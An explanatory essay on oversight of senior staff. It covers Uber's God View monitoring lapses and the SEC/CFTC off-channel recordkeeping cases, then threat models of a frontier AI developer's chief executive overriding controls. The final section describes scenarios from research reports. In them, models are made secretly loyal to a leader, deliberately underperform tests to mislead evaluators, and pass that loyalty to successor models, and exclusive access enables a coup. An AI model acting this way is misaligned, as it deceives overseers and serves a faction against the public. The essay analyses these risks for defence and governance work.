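Julia Allison, a guest at Uber's 2011 launch party in Chicago, recalled that the company showed a live map of riders as entertainment. According to the Daily Dot, she saw a screen with the names and live positions of up to 30 prominent people riding in New York. She called it "Creepy Stalker View" and texted one of the riders, the entrepreneur Peter Sims, who was furious.

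The 2014 incident involved Josh Mohrer, Uber's general manager in New York. *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations* (Gibson, 2014) quotes BuzzFeed's account of its reporter Johana Bhuiyan arriving by Uber to interview him. Mohrer was waiting outside with his phone. "There you are," he said. "I was tracking you." Two months earlier, he had e-mailed her logs of her past rides while answering questions about Lyft, a competitor. He had not asked her permission either time.

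The logs came from stored trip records, so removing passengers' names from the live map would not have prevented the first incident. Bhuiyan learned of both incidents involving her from Mohrer, and Sims learned of his from a guest at the party. The press accounts mention no internal check that caught any of the three incidents.

The story spread quickly because BuzzFeed had just reported that another executive, Emil Michael, had suggested hiring researchers to look into the private lives of critical journalists. Uber investigated Mohrer and said about ten days later that it had disciplined him. BuzzFeed News' *Uber NYC General Manager Faced "Disciplinary Actions" For Privacy Violations* reports that the company would not say how it had disciplined him or who had investigated. Uber's head of communications said the company had always had a policy against such access, although it published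 the policy only after the story broke. If the policy already existed, Mohrer broke it, but Uber seems to have relied on little besides employees' willingness to obey, which makes the case partly management override and partly a missing control.

### The monitoring Uber announced

On 18 November 2014 Uber said its policy prohibited "all employees at every level" from opening a rider's or driver's data, except for a limited set of legitimate business purposes. As written, the policy covered the chief executive. Uber also said that access was "closely monitored and audited by data security specialists on an ongoing basis".

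According to the FTC's 2017 complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, Uber developed an automated system in December 2014 to monitor staff access, but did not design or staff it to review access by thousands of employees and contingent workers effectively. In about August 2015, Uber stopped using the system and began developing a replacement. From then until May 2016, it did not follow up in time on automated alerts about possible misuse of personal information. The November statement remained on Uber's website throughout.

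Uber settled the case, so these remain allegations, but the problem they describe is common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5,000 employees each open 20 customer records a day and software flags one lookup in every 200, producing 500 alerts a day. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes to check, the company needs more than ten full-time analysts. Two analysts can check 96 alerts a day, which leaves a backlog of more than 8,000 after 20 working days.

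Most of the 500 alerts will have innocent causes, such as a support agent opening several records after a traffic accident. An alert about a manager following a journalist would be in the same queue. The company could truthfully say that its software had flagged the search, even if nobody opened the alert for three months.

### Executives' accounts and executives' searches

For about six months from August 2015, the FTC alleges, the only accounts Uber monitored were those of "internal high-profile users, such as Uber executives". A hurried reader might take this to mean that Uber was watching its executives. But the monitoring concerned the accounts they had as users of Uber, and it depended on whose data somebody opened:

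| Who searches | Whose data | Monitored in this period? |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | An executive's | Yes |
| Executive | Another executive's | Yes |
| Executive | A journalist's | Only if a colleague reported it |
| Support agent | A former partner's | Only if a colleague reported it |

The monitoring protected leaders' data but examined leaders' own conduct only when one of them looked up another. If Mohrer had opened Bhuiyan's account during those months, the system would have ignored it because she was not an Uber insider. A colleague would have had to notice the search and report a senior manager. Mohrer tracked her on his own phone, so a colleague might not have seen anything to report.

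A small team cannot check everything, so it may be reasonable to start with high-profile accounts. Curious employees are more likely to look up a well-known executive than a stranger, and a leak of her movements could put her in danger.

The shortage of staff doesn't explain why Uber left out executives' searches, though, because there are few executives. In the invented company, if 40 executives each opened one customer record a day, checking every search would take an analyst less than seven hours a day. One more employee could have covered the people whom subordinates were least likely to report. She might not have dared to question their searches, but she would have seen them.

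### Claims by former security staff

In an October 2016 court declaration signed under penalty of perjury, Ward Spangenberg alleged that Uber employees could track politicians, celebrities, former partners and former spouses. Uber had hired him as a forensic investigator in March 2015 and fired him 11 months later. He was suing the company for age discrimination and whistleblower retaliation, and Uber denied his allegations.

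Reveal's *Uber said it protects you from spying but security sources say otherwise*, published that December, also drew on four other former members of Uber's security staff. One of them, Michael Sierchio, said employees could look up anyone's ride "with the flimsiest of justifications" and without approval. He and Spangenberg said thousands of employees could still do so after Uber promised New York's Attorney General that it would restrict access. Spangenberg said a pop-up message warned staff that Uber was monitoring them, but few took it seriously.

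He also said that Uber flagged searches for customers it had labelled "MVPs", which did not protect customers without the label. This resembles the narrow monitoring described in the FTC complaint, and he worked at Uber for most of the months in question. But the FTC described monitoring for internal users, not customers, so the two lists may have been different.

Spangenberg's account of monitoring is more favorable to Uber than the FTC's. He told Reveal that an internal audit team, which he assisted, searched database activity for abnormal patterns and referred the people it caught to human resources for dismissal. The FTC alleges that Uber did no general monitoring of this kind for about six months. Both accounts may be right if he was describing the period before August 2015.

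Uber said it had fired "fewer than 10" employees for improper access and that many staff needed customer data to give refunds or investigate accidents. Fortune (2016) published a memo in which John Flynn, a senior security executive, told employees that much of the story was "out of date". Flynn could be right even if former employees described 2015 accurately.

An investigator who can search everyone's e-mail can also search for messages about himself, and the dispute over Spangenberg's dismissal raises the question of who checks the investigators. Uber said it had fired him for violating its code of conduct and reformatting his computer. He had also got into trouble for opening e-mails about his own performance review. He said he was testing a program for searching company e-mail, that his computer had crashed, and that Uber was looking for an excuse to get rid of him.

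Spangenberg also alleged that Uber deleted files it had a legal duty to keep, and remotely encrypted computers when foreign authorities raided its offices. Uber denied the deletions and said it had an obligation to protect personal information. Some evidence for the encryption allegation comes from Quebec court records. Reveal reported that, according to those records, tax investigators with a warrant found that computers in Uber's Montreal office had been remotely restarted and apparently encrypted. A judge wrote in 2016 that Uber's actions had "all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice", a finding Uber was appealing.

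### The New York settlement

New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, wrote to Uber about God View on 20 November 2014. His office later extended its investigation to a data breach involving drivers' licence numbers. Uber signed a settlement on 28 December 2015, and the state signed it on 5 January 2016.

The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required Uber to restrict location data to designated employees with a legitimate business purpose, and to enforce the restriction with technical controls and a formal approval process, which is better than a written policy alone. Attorney General Eric Schneiderman told BuzzFeed News that the settlement protected riders from potential abuse by "company executives and staff". But Uber would decide which employees to designate, and the text did not require that someone outside the executives' management decide whether executives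 got access.

Uber paid the settlement's $20,000 penalty because it had waited more than five months to report the breach, although the penalty is often associated with God View. Uber paid no financial penalty for letting a manager track a reporter.

Uber also had to assess its own controls regularly and review its policies on certain personal data "at least bi-annually". The settlement required no outside auditor and set no end date for these duties. The Attorney General could ask for proof of compliance, but no more than once a year.

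The FTC's later complaint casts doubt on Uber's statement to New York that it had "begun auditing employee access to personally identifiable information in general". According to the complaint, Uber was monitoring only access to the accounts of executives and similar insiders during the months when it signed the settlement. Uber may have made the statement earlier, when its first system was still running, or may have meant some other form of auditing. The Attorney General could cancel the settlement if a material statement proved inaccurate, but he would have needed a way to discover the inaccuracy, and Uber held the evidence.

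### Twenty years of assessments

The FTC announced its own settlement in August 2017. Both counts in its complaint concerned false or misleading statements, one about monitoring staff access to data and the other about data security. As in the SEC's case against Hewlett-Packard, the regulator acted against what the company had told the public. The first count depended on Uber's claim that it closely monitored access, so a company with equally poor monitoring that had made no such claim might have escaped action.

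The FTC then reopened the settlement because Uber had concealed another breach. According to the FTC's revised complaint of 2018, intruders had downloaded data including about 25.6 million names and e-mail addresses. Uber learned of this in November 2016, while the agency was investigating its security. It paid the attackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who responsibly report security flaws, and did not tell the FTC for a year. Uber knew about the breach and had responded to it, so an unread alert cannot explain the delay. The company withheld the information from an outside body that could have imposed consequences.

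The FTC gave final approval to the revised order on 26 October 2018. Uber must not misrepresent how it monitors internal access to customer data, and must run a comprehensive privacy programme. An independent professional must assess the programme at the outset and then every two years for 20 years, and Uber must send the results to the FTC. The revision also requires Uber to report certain future breaches and to address how it reviews reports of security flaws, as Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Revises Its Security Settlement with Uber* (2018) explains. The revision imposed no fine, but Uber could face civil penalties if it fails to report such breaches.

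The FTC's arrangement is stronger than New York's because the assessor comes from outside and the regulator receives the report without having to ask. Under the 2017 version, assessors needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection, and an FTC official had to approve them, so executives could not choose an assessor on their own.

The press often called these reviews audits, but the term in the order is "assessments." The World Privacy Forum (2018), a research and advocacy group, objected that an assessment falls well short of an audit. The difference could matter for monitoring, because an assessor might certify that Uber has a suitable system for detecting misuse without sampling alerts to check when someone opened each one. An assessor who looked only at the current system would also miss a lapse that began and ended between two assessments, as one could if it were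 similar to the lapse the FTC alleged, which lasted about nine months.

FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter supported the order and thought its terms would protect consumers well. But in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2018), she argued that the agency should have more authority and remedies.

### Testing whether anyone reads the log

Uber's case shows that an outsider learns little from a company's statement that it logs access. Software cannot raise an alert about a search without some record of it, so Uber evidently had records during the months when it left alerts unreviewed. An auditor who asked only whether a log existed would have found no problem.

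An audit committee could easily test whether the company monitors who reads customer data. It could have someone open a customer's record without a business reason, first from a support agent's account and then from an executive's, and measure how long an analyst takes to ask why. If the analyst questions the support agent within a day but never questions the executive, the control works only for junior staff.

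It is harder to judge whether a company acts on what it reads. Uber's "fewer than 10" dismissals could reflect rare abuse, weak detection or lenient punishment. A committee would need to know how many alerts analysts had confirmed as misuse, what happened in each case, and how senior the person was. It would also need to see the cases closed without action, because a favour to an executive would appear there.

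The same questions apply to an AI developer's usage log for its model. "Monitoring executives' accounts" could mean protecting executives' conversations from curious engineers or reviewing what executives ask the model to do.

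## Recording senior staff: the SEC and CFTC off-channel cases

US financial firms have a legal duty to keep their employees' business messages. From December 2021 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, penalised one firm after another for "off-channel" business, meaning business conducted on services the firm does not record. At the bank JPMorgan, employees up to the rank of managing director discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones, so many of the records the bank should have kept did not exist. Uber, by contrast, had records of its staff's searches but, according to the FTC, did not review them properly.

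### Which messages a firm must keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a broker-dealer must keep all communications it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal ones. It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Separate SEC rules govern investment advisers and dealers in security-based swaps, which are contracts tied to particular securities, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The CFTC has its own rules for swap dealers.

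A firm's duty to preserve a message doesn't depend on the device used to send it. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a law firm's commentary, the SEC said in 2001 that the duty depends on the message's content and audience. Suppose a managing director texts a trader from her own phone. The firm need not keep "Lunch at one?" but must keep "Tell the client we can do 40.25". If the firm doesn't archive messages from either phone, it is in breach for failing to keep the second message, even if the price was fair and the client was happy.

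Many messages fall in between, such as "The client is furious, call me". Sidley points out that the SEC has never defined the phrase "business as such", which has been in the rule since 1961.

### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

The SEC used to require broker-dealers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 it added an audit trail as a second option, and firms had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. The SEC (2022) said the change would give firms more flexibility while still protecting the authenticity of the original records.

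Suppose a trader writes "sell 5,000" at 10:02 and somebody changes it to "sell 500" at 16:40. Unalterable storage keeps the original and stores the later version separately. With an audit trail, the live record may read "sell 500", but the system must also keep the time of the change, the identity of the person who made it (where applicable), and enough information to recreate the original. An audit trail is safe only if the person who can change the record cannot also change its history. Cryptography can help enforce that restriction, but a firm still has to decide who administers the system.

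A broker-dealer must also have someone promise regulators access to its records. Before the amendments, this had to be an outside party who could download the records and who promised in writing to help regulators obtain them. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the firm may now designate one of its own executive officers instead. That officer can access the records directly or through a specialist who reports to the officer. The SEC had first proposed to drop the outside party, but kept it as an option.

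For management override, this looks like a step backwards, because an executive officer usually reports to the chief executive and an outside party does not. The officer's formal commitment to the regulator gives him a reason to refuse an improper order, but he is still the chief executive's subordinate.

Cloud companies that store a broker-dealer's records may sign a lighter undertaking, in which they promise not to "impede or prevent" an SEC examination. They may do so only if the broker-dealer can reach its records without their help, including help with decryption.

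The storage system must automatically verify that it saves records completely and accurately, but it can only check what reaches it. The off-channel cases were about messages that never reached it, such as texts between two private phones.

### JPMorgan and the sweeps that followed

The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) announced the first of these settlements on 17 December 2021. JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted that its employees often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal e-mail from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that the firm had preserved none of these messages. It paid $125 million, and the CFTC (2021) ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million the same day. The CFTC traced the practice back to at least July 2015, according to FX News Group's *CFTC, SEC fine JPMorgan $200M for WhatsApp messages, recordkeeping violations*.

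Hewlett-Packard settled with the SEC without admitting wrongdoing, but JPMorgan admitted the facts, including that its conduct had hampered other SEC investigations. During those years the SEC had sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous cases, and the firm frequently did not search its employees' personal devices. As a result, SEC staff received some evidence late and never received other evidence.

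The SEC said it had opened further investigations as a result. On 27 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced settlements totalling more than $710 million with affiliates of 11 financial institutions. They too admitted the facts.

The total usually given for the SEC's sweeps is $2.2 billion from more than 100 registrants. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, attributes this figure to a letter from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the industry's main trade association. Sidley gives a much lower figure of over $1.1 billion since 2022 for the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The two figures may cover different cases. One banking group can also include several registrants. Using the higher total, the average SEC penalty was at most $22 million per registrant, but the amounts varied widely. AltsWire's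 *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* mentions one group of firms that together paid $63.1 million.

### Managing directors who broke their own rule

JPMorgan's policies prohibited unapproved channels. The SEC found that managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing those policies, used personal devices for firm business anyway. The practice was firm-wide, and nobody inside the firm hid it. The SEC's order, which NYU Law's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* quotes, refers to employees "including those at senior levels".

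Many of these managers may only have wanted a quick answer from a client, so much of their conduct may have been override only in the Minnesota State Auditor's broader sense, which requires no bad motive. But a supervisor who texts clients from her own phone is still badly placed to discipline an analyst for doing the same.

Every off-channel message had a recipient who could, in principle, have reported it. But when a managing director messages a junior colleague on WhatsApp, the easiest response is to reply there, which also breaks the policy. The junior colleague then cannot report the director without revealing their own breach. WorldCom's accountants were in a similar position once they had posted the first false entry.

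The SEC also charged the firm with failing to reasonably supervise its employees. This charge is useful against senior misconduct because the regulator does not have to prove that anyone gave an order, only that the people responsible for stopping the practice did not stop it. But the firm paid the $125 million penalty, so the cost ultimately fell on JPMorgan's shareholders, and the SEC's announcement named no managing director.

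### Consultants, phone checks, attestations and pay

JPMorgan agreed to hire a compliance consultant to review how it retained messages on personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the policy. The second part of the review matters more for senior staff, because a bank with an excellent policy can still dismiss analysts for breaches that bring a managing director only an informal warning. A consultant can compare penalties across ranks only if the bank records each person's rank, breach and penalty.

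A bank can inspect a sample of phones to find out who is still using WhatsApp, which a review of its policies would not reveal. Suppose it has 40 managing directors, six of whom do business on private apps, and a reviewer inspects ten of their phones, chosen at random. The chance of including at least one of the six is about 85 percent, so the sample will probably show that the bank has a problem. But the chance of including any particular managing director is only 25 percent. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to check on one powerful person, and a bank that wants to know about its chief executive has to include her phone in every inspection.

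She may also have set her messages to delete themselves. The reviewer would then see only that she has the app, which proves very little. The recipient's phone might still have a copy, and the firm's own archive may show where a conversation moved to an unrecorded channel. The reviewer would have reason to ask about an e-mail that says "check your WhatsApp" and is followed by two days of silence and then a completed deal.

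Firms can also make employees attest, perhaps every quarter, that they have used only approved channels. A manager who has signed an attestation cannot claim that she did not know the rule if a reviewer later finds off-channel messages, though the attestation does not itself detect them. Honest employees may also use the form to admit a lapse, if the penalty for admitting it is lighter than the penalty for being caught.

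Cutting offenders' pay would correct part of the problem with company fines. A percentage of the bonus makes more sense than a fixed deduction, because losing $5,000 would hurt an assistant but hardly trouble a managing director. Someone other than the offender's superior should decide on the deduction, since the superior may have been in the same group chat.

The SEC invited firms to report their own failures and published an e-mail address for the purpose. A firm has little reason to report itself unless it expects a smaller penalty. According to NYU Law, JPMorgan cooperated and took remedial steps before it settled, but it is unclear how much these reduced the penalty. The executives who would have to approve a self-report may also be among the people it describes.

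### Were the penalties fair?

Critics object that the regulators imposed enormous penalties without showing that anyone had lost money. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissenting from one case in September 2024, wrote that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance", according to Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026). A firm with thousands of employees cannot stop every one of them from answering a client's text. SIFMA complains that the SEC applied strict liability, under which a firm's good-faith efforts are no defence.

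SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that the broker-dealers surveyed spent between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storing communications. Of the firms surveyed, 44 percent had never permanently deleted messages they had decided they did not need to keep, which SIFMA attributes to fear of enforcement. These figures need care because SIFMA is lobbying for a narrower rule and describes its surveys as small and informal. SIFMA also says that large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday and therefore over 1 trillion a year, which is wrong, since 250 such days would make 7 billion.

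Reviewing personal phones also raises a privacy problem, because a reviewer looking for one conversation with a client will see some of the owner's messages to doctors, spouses and children. Issuing company phones solves most of this problem for honest employees, but it doesn't stop a manager from using a second phone.

The SEC responds to the complaint about harm by arguing that missing records make harm more difficult for it to find. Its former chairman, Gary Gensler, said that traders in the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 had used unofficial channels. In February 2021 the CFTC sued a trader for allegedly misleading its staff about messages he had deleted from a personal device after the staff asked for them to be preserved. The SEC's argument is strong because nobody can show what a missing message contained. But it would justify a penalty of any size, since a regulator can imagine more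 harm when less evidence survives.

Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the sweep made firms work harder at keeping records. That is plausible, but the extra effort does not prove that fewer managers now use WhatsApp.

Strict liability is harsh on a firm that tried to comply, but it makes senior staff easier to control because whether a managing director used a recorded channel is a question of fact. Arguments about her purpose favour the person with better lawyers. It would be reasonable to keep strict liability for deciding whether a breach occurred and to consider the firm's efforts when setting the penalty.

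### Enforcement slows, and the SEC plans a narrower rule

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, has said of the sweep, "That's not how a regulator should have acted." AltsWire reports that enforcement slowed considerably after the change of leadership. It did not stop entirely. A March 2026 article by Milbank discusses a contested charge that had survived a motion to dismiss, which means the case could proceed but not that the court had decided who was right.

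The duty was still in force in July 2026, when the eCFR still had the old "business as such" wording. That month the SEC published an agenda with two proposals, both labelled "deregulatory", to amend the record rules for broker-dealers and advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the proposals were due in October and that one would clarify or remove the disputed phrase. On 30 November, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for advisers. Gibson Dunn expects some resistance within the agency, which finished modernising Rule 17a-4 only in 2022.

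Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* explains that under a separate FINRA proposal of July 2026, firms would no longer need a senior person to approve every communication aimed at retail customers before use, and could decide by risk which ones need approval. An SEC amendment would not change the CFTC's own record rules. National Law Review's *Firm Settles SEC and CFTC Recordkeeping Violations* lists several CFTC rules that JPMorgan broke.

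One of SIFMA's requests would seriously weaken the rule as a check on managers. SIFMA wants firms to keep an internal message only if at least one participant is registered to do securities business, and even then it would exclude one-to-one messages. Most of these are trivial, and dropping them would save storage, but a boss who gives an improper order is also likely to send it privately to one subordinate.

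SIFMA would also exclude bot-generated content and count only exchanges between two or more people. If a company used that definition for its AI logs, a chief executive's conversation with a model would not count, because she would be the only person in it.

### How far the precedent reaches AI developers

The cases show that a law can require companies to record their most senior staff, and that regulators will fine companies heavily for failing to do so. They are weaker evidence that recording deters misconduct or moves it to unrecorded channels. Some people surely switched to WhatsApp because their firm could not read it, but staff at JPMorgan used it openly, which suggests that many used it because their clients did.

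Enforcement also depended on regulators' authority over the firms. A broker-dealer must register with the SEC, let SEC staff examine its records, and promptly produce any they request. If an SEC investigator knows that two bankers negotiated a deal but receives no messages about it, the investigator has grounds to ask where they are. Rule 17a-4 gives no one the power to demand records from an AI developer that isn't a broker-dealer. If such a developer promises to log its chief executive's use of a model and then stops, an outsider may have no right to demand the log.

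In one respect, a developer can record its senior staff more easily than a bank can. A banker can move a conversation off the record in seconds with a free app, but a frontier model needs expensive hardware that the developer usually controls or rents. If the servers that run the model also create the log, the chief executive cannot avoid it by switching phones. She would have to run a copy of the model on unlogged machines, use another company's model, or ask an engineer to do the work for her. In the last case, the log would be complete but would show only the engineer's name, and the instruction that explained the session might be in a text message on her private phone.

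## How a chief executive could override controls on a frontier model

Even if a chief executive can't avoid the usage log by switching phones, she may have authority over everyone who keeps it. Her opportunities for override depend on which decisions she can make alone or through people whose pay and promotion she controls. They also depend on how much work she can give to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents may replace the employees whose help she would otherwise need.

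### What the leader of a developer commands

In an ordinary company hierarchy, the chief executive has the final say over six things that affect the control of a frontier model:

| What she commands | A legitimate reason to use it | The check that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Different jobs need different models | The limit on who may open an unreleased or helpful-only model |
| Logging settings | Legal advice and dismissals are confidential | The completeness of the usage log |
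| Compute allocation | Research teams compete for chips | The review of unusually large jobs |
| Choice of model version | Safety researchers need models that don't refuse | The model's own refusals |
| The security team | Someone must protect the model from theft | Alerts about suspicious use by insiders |
| Internal investigations | The company must look into complaints | The response to an alert |

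The division of authority will differ between developers, and outsiders know little about it. Even public knowledge of how far AI has automated the companies' own research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Compute allocation affects what a model can do as well as a project's budget. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that giving OpenAI's o1 model more computing power at the time of use raised its score on a mathematics test from around 20 percent to around 80 percent. An executive who gives her own project more chips may therefore have a more capable system than her colleagues, even if everyone uses the same version of the model.

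The six powers are most dangerous together. If the chief executive could change only the logging settings, the security team might still notice her use of compute. But she may also command that team and any investigation.

### Waivers, orders and false evidence

A developer could exempt its chief executive's account from monitoring, much as Enron's board waived a rule for its finance chief. Forethought warns that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find it hard to stop them. Review would then fail, because analysts can't question sessions they aren't allowed to see.

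A waiver from the board is safer than one from the head of security, who works for the chief executive requesting it. But directors may not realise how much they are allowing. Permission to use an internal model without logging might cover a writing assistant one year and several hundred agents the next, with no change in wording.

A chief executive can defeat a two-person approval rule by giving orders to subordinates, because both approvers could expect to suffer for refusing, as WorldCom's accountants could. But if an engineer starts a job for the chief executive and the engineer's manager approves it, at least both of them know what happened.

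A chief executive could use false evidence to mislead the board or an outside evaluator about what a model can do or what the company uses it for. In the simplest case, the chief executive's staff write a misleading summary. Forethought describes a stranger case, in which a model secretly loyal to a company's leaders deliberately does badly in tests to hide its abilities from outsiders. The evaluator would run the right tests and record the scores accurately but still reach the wrong conclusion. Independent verification fails in such cases because the source of the evidence is compromised, as prosecutors say it was at Wirecard.

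### When agents replace subordinates

Executives who commit ordinary fraud usually need help from staff, who can refuse or report them. Suppose a chief executive wants a confidential analysis of which directors might vote to remove her and how to change their minds. A chief of staff, a lawyer and two analysts could prepare it, but any of them might decide the company shouldn't pay for this and tell a director. If she gives the work to AI agents instead, those four people won't know about it.

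Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow unethical orders as a crucial check on power, and cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry it out. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the whole country learned from the resignations that something was wrong. If an AI agent declines a request in a private session, nobody else learns of it unless the system alerts someone. Forethought therefore recommends configuring models to notify independent parties when a user asks for help with a coup.

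Fewer employees also means fewer potential whistleblowers. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A company that shrank from 10,000 people to 100 would lose 99 percent of the people who might notice misconduct, and those who stayed would probably be closer to the leadership.

An agent's transcript can preserve a chief executive's every instruction word for word, so it can be better evidence than the memory of a chief of staff, who may only half remember a conversation. But the chief executive may be able to have the transcript deleted, which she can't do with an employee's memory. When agents replace employees, it therefore matters much more who controls the logs.

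Segregation of duties also becomes less reliable. If one agent prepares a payment and another approves it, both may be copies of the same model with the same instructions, whereas an accountant and a clerk each have their own conscience and a career to lose. A developer could restore some independence by using models from different companies or by keeping a person at one of the steps. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of it.

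### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's main concern is a coup, in which one person or a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state. Its argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning, and is far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when Forethought published the argument. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Forethought argues that such AI could end this dependence, and it identifies three risk factors.

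The first, singular loyalty, is open obedience to one leader or a small group. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The company ends up with an AI workforce that will carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, even if nobody is planning a coup. Those instructions could include building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

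A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. It is more flexible than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on a few rare inputs, because a secretly loyal model would look for ways to advance that person or group's interests in any situation. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive has research agents that obey only her. She tells them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model passes the loyalty on when it helps to design its successor. Eventually a government or an army deploys one of the later models, and no human other than the chief executive needs to know about the loyalty.

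According to an April 2025 paper, it would have been very difficult at the time to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. It would have taken a great deal of technical work, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to discover. Automated research could supply the labour, but it is less clear that the loyalty would stay hidden, because detection methods will improve too. Auditors could test a model's behaviour, examine its internal workings or search its training data, but a company far ahead of its auditors might still be able to hide a loyalty from them.

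Exclusive access, the third risk factor, means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than everybody else. This can be dangerous even if the models have no special loyalty to anyone. At present many researchers need access to a developer's best models to do their jobs, but they would no longer need it if agents took over the research. Even a short period of exclusive access might be dangerous, because AI could improve quickly in that time. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, though this is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened.

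Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in the same month, start from the lack of rules for internal use, whereas Forethought starts from a leader's ambitions. They point out that a developer might give the whole company access to an internal system, or limit access to selected teams, a few leaders or, in the extreme case, the chief executive. Narrow access reduces the number of people who could accidentally misuse the system or steal it, but also the number who know what it can do. Its users might only ask it occasional questions, or they might let it replace most of the organisation.

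Stix and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to build a better one, uses that to build the next, and tells outsiders little about either. They think the power a company gained this way could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They largely set aside misuse by individual insiders, although a footnote gives the example of an employee who tampers with training so that successive models remain loyal to him.

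Both reports are based on scenarios, and their arguments depend on AI becoming able to replace most of the people who now run a developer. They are therefore not independent evidence that a chief executive would do any of this.

### One percent of 30,000 agents

Anthropic has published a figure that gives some idea of the labour involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in Bloomberg, gives the number as "over 30,000".

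Suppose the leader of a developer of that size diverted 1 percent of the agents, or 300, to a private project. Running day and night, they would work 300 × 168 = 50,400 agent-hours a week, as many hours as 1,260 people working 40 hours each. Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at Anthropic has done this. But 1 percent may be within the normal daily variation in a company's computing load, in which case compute records alone would not reveal the diversion.

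An agent-hour may produce more or less than an hour of human work. An agent may write in a minute what takes an engineer an afternoon, or spend all night pursuing a mistake. It may be waiting for a test to finish, or trying the same idea as nine other agents. If ten agent-hours produced as much useful work as one human hour, the 300 agents would replace 126 people. If one agent-hour produced as much as three human hours, they would replace 3,780. Both rates are invented, and the true rate surely varies by task.

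Agents also fail at long tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation organisation METR found that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. METR's usual measure allows the model to fail half the time, so someone has to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

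An executive who used agents for a secret project would have trouble checking their work. If she spent a 40-hour week reviewing the work of 300 agents running around the clock, she would have less than three seconds for each agent-hour. If she asked employees to help, they would learn about the project. She could have other agents do the checking, but then she would be relying on work that no person had examined. This is a considerable deterrent when one serious error could expose her, though it will weaken as the models become more reliable.

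### How strong is the case?

No leader of an AI developer is publicly known to have attempted such a takeover, and all of Forethought's coup scenarios are illustrative. The lack of cases is only weak evidence against the argument, because the argument is mostly about future systems, but it means that nobody can estimate the probability of one from experience. The accounting frauds show that some executives override controls when they have the opportunity, but not that an executive who would inflate profits would also try to overthrow a government.

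Current agents also still need people. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that a human still supervises work at that level and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to Globaia's summary of a review that METR carried out inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Someone who wanted to insert a secret loyalty would therefore probably still need several skilled researchers, any of whom could reveal the plan.

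The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months is a reason not to rely on this for long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking the change, including the capital share of research spending. If a developer's spending shifted steadily from researchers to chips, its board could see that it was losing human checks while some still remained.

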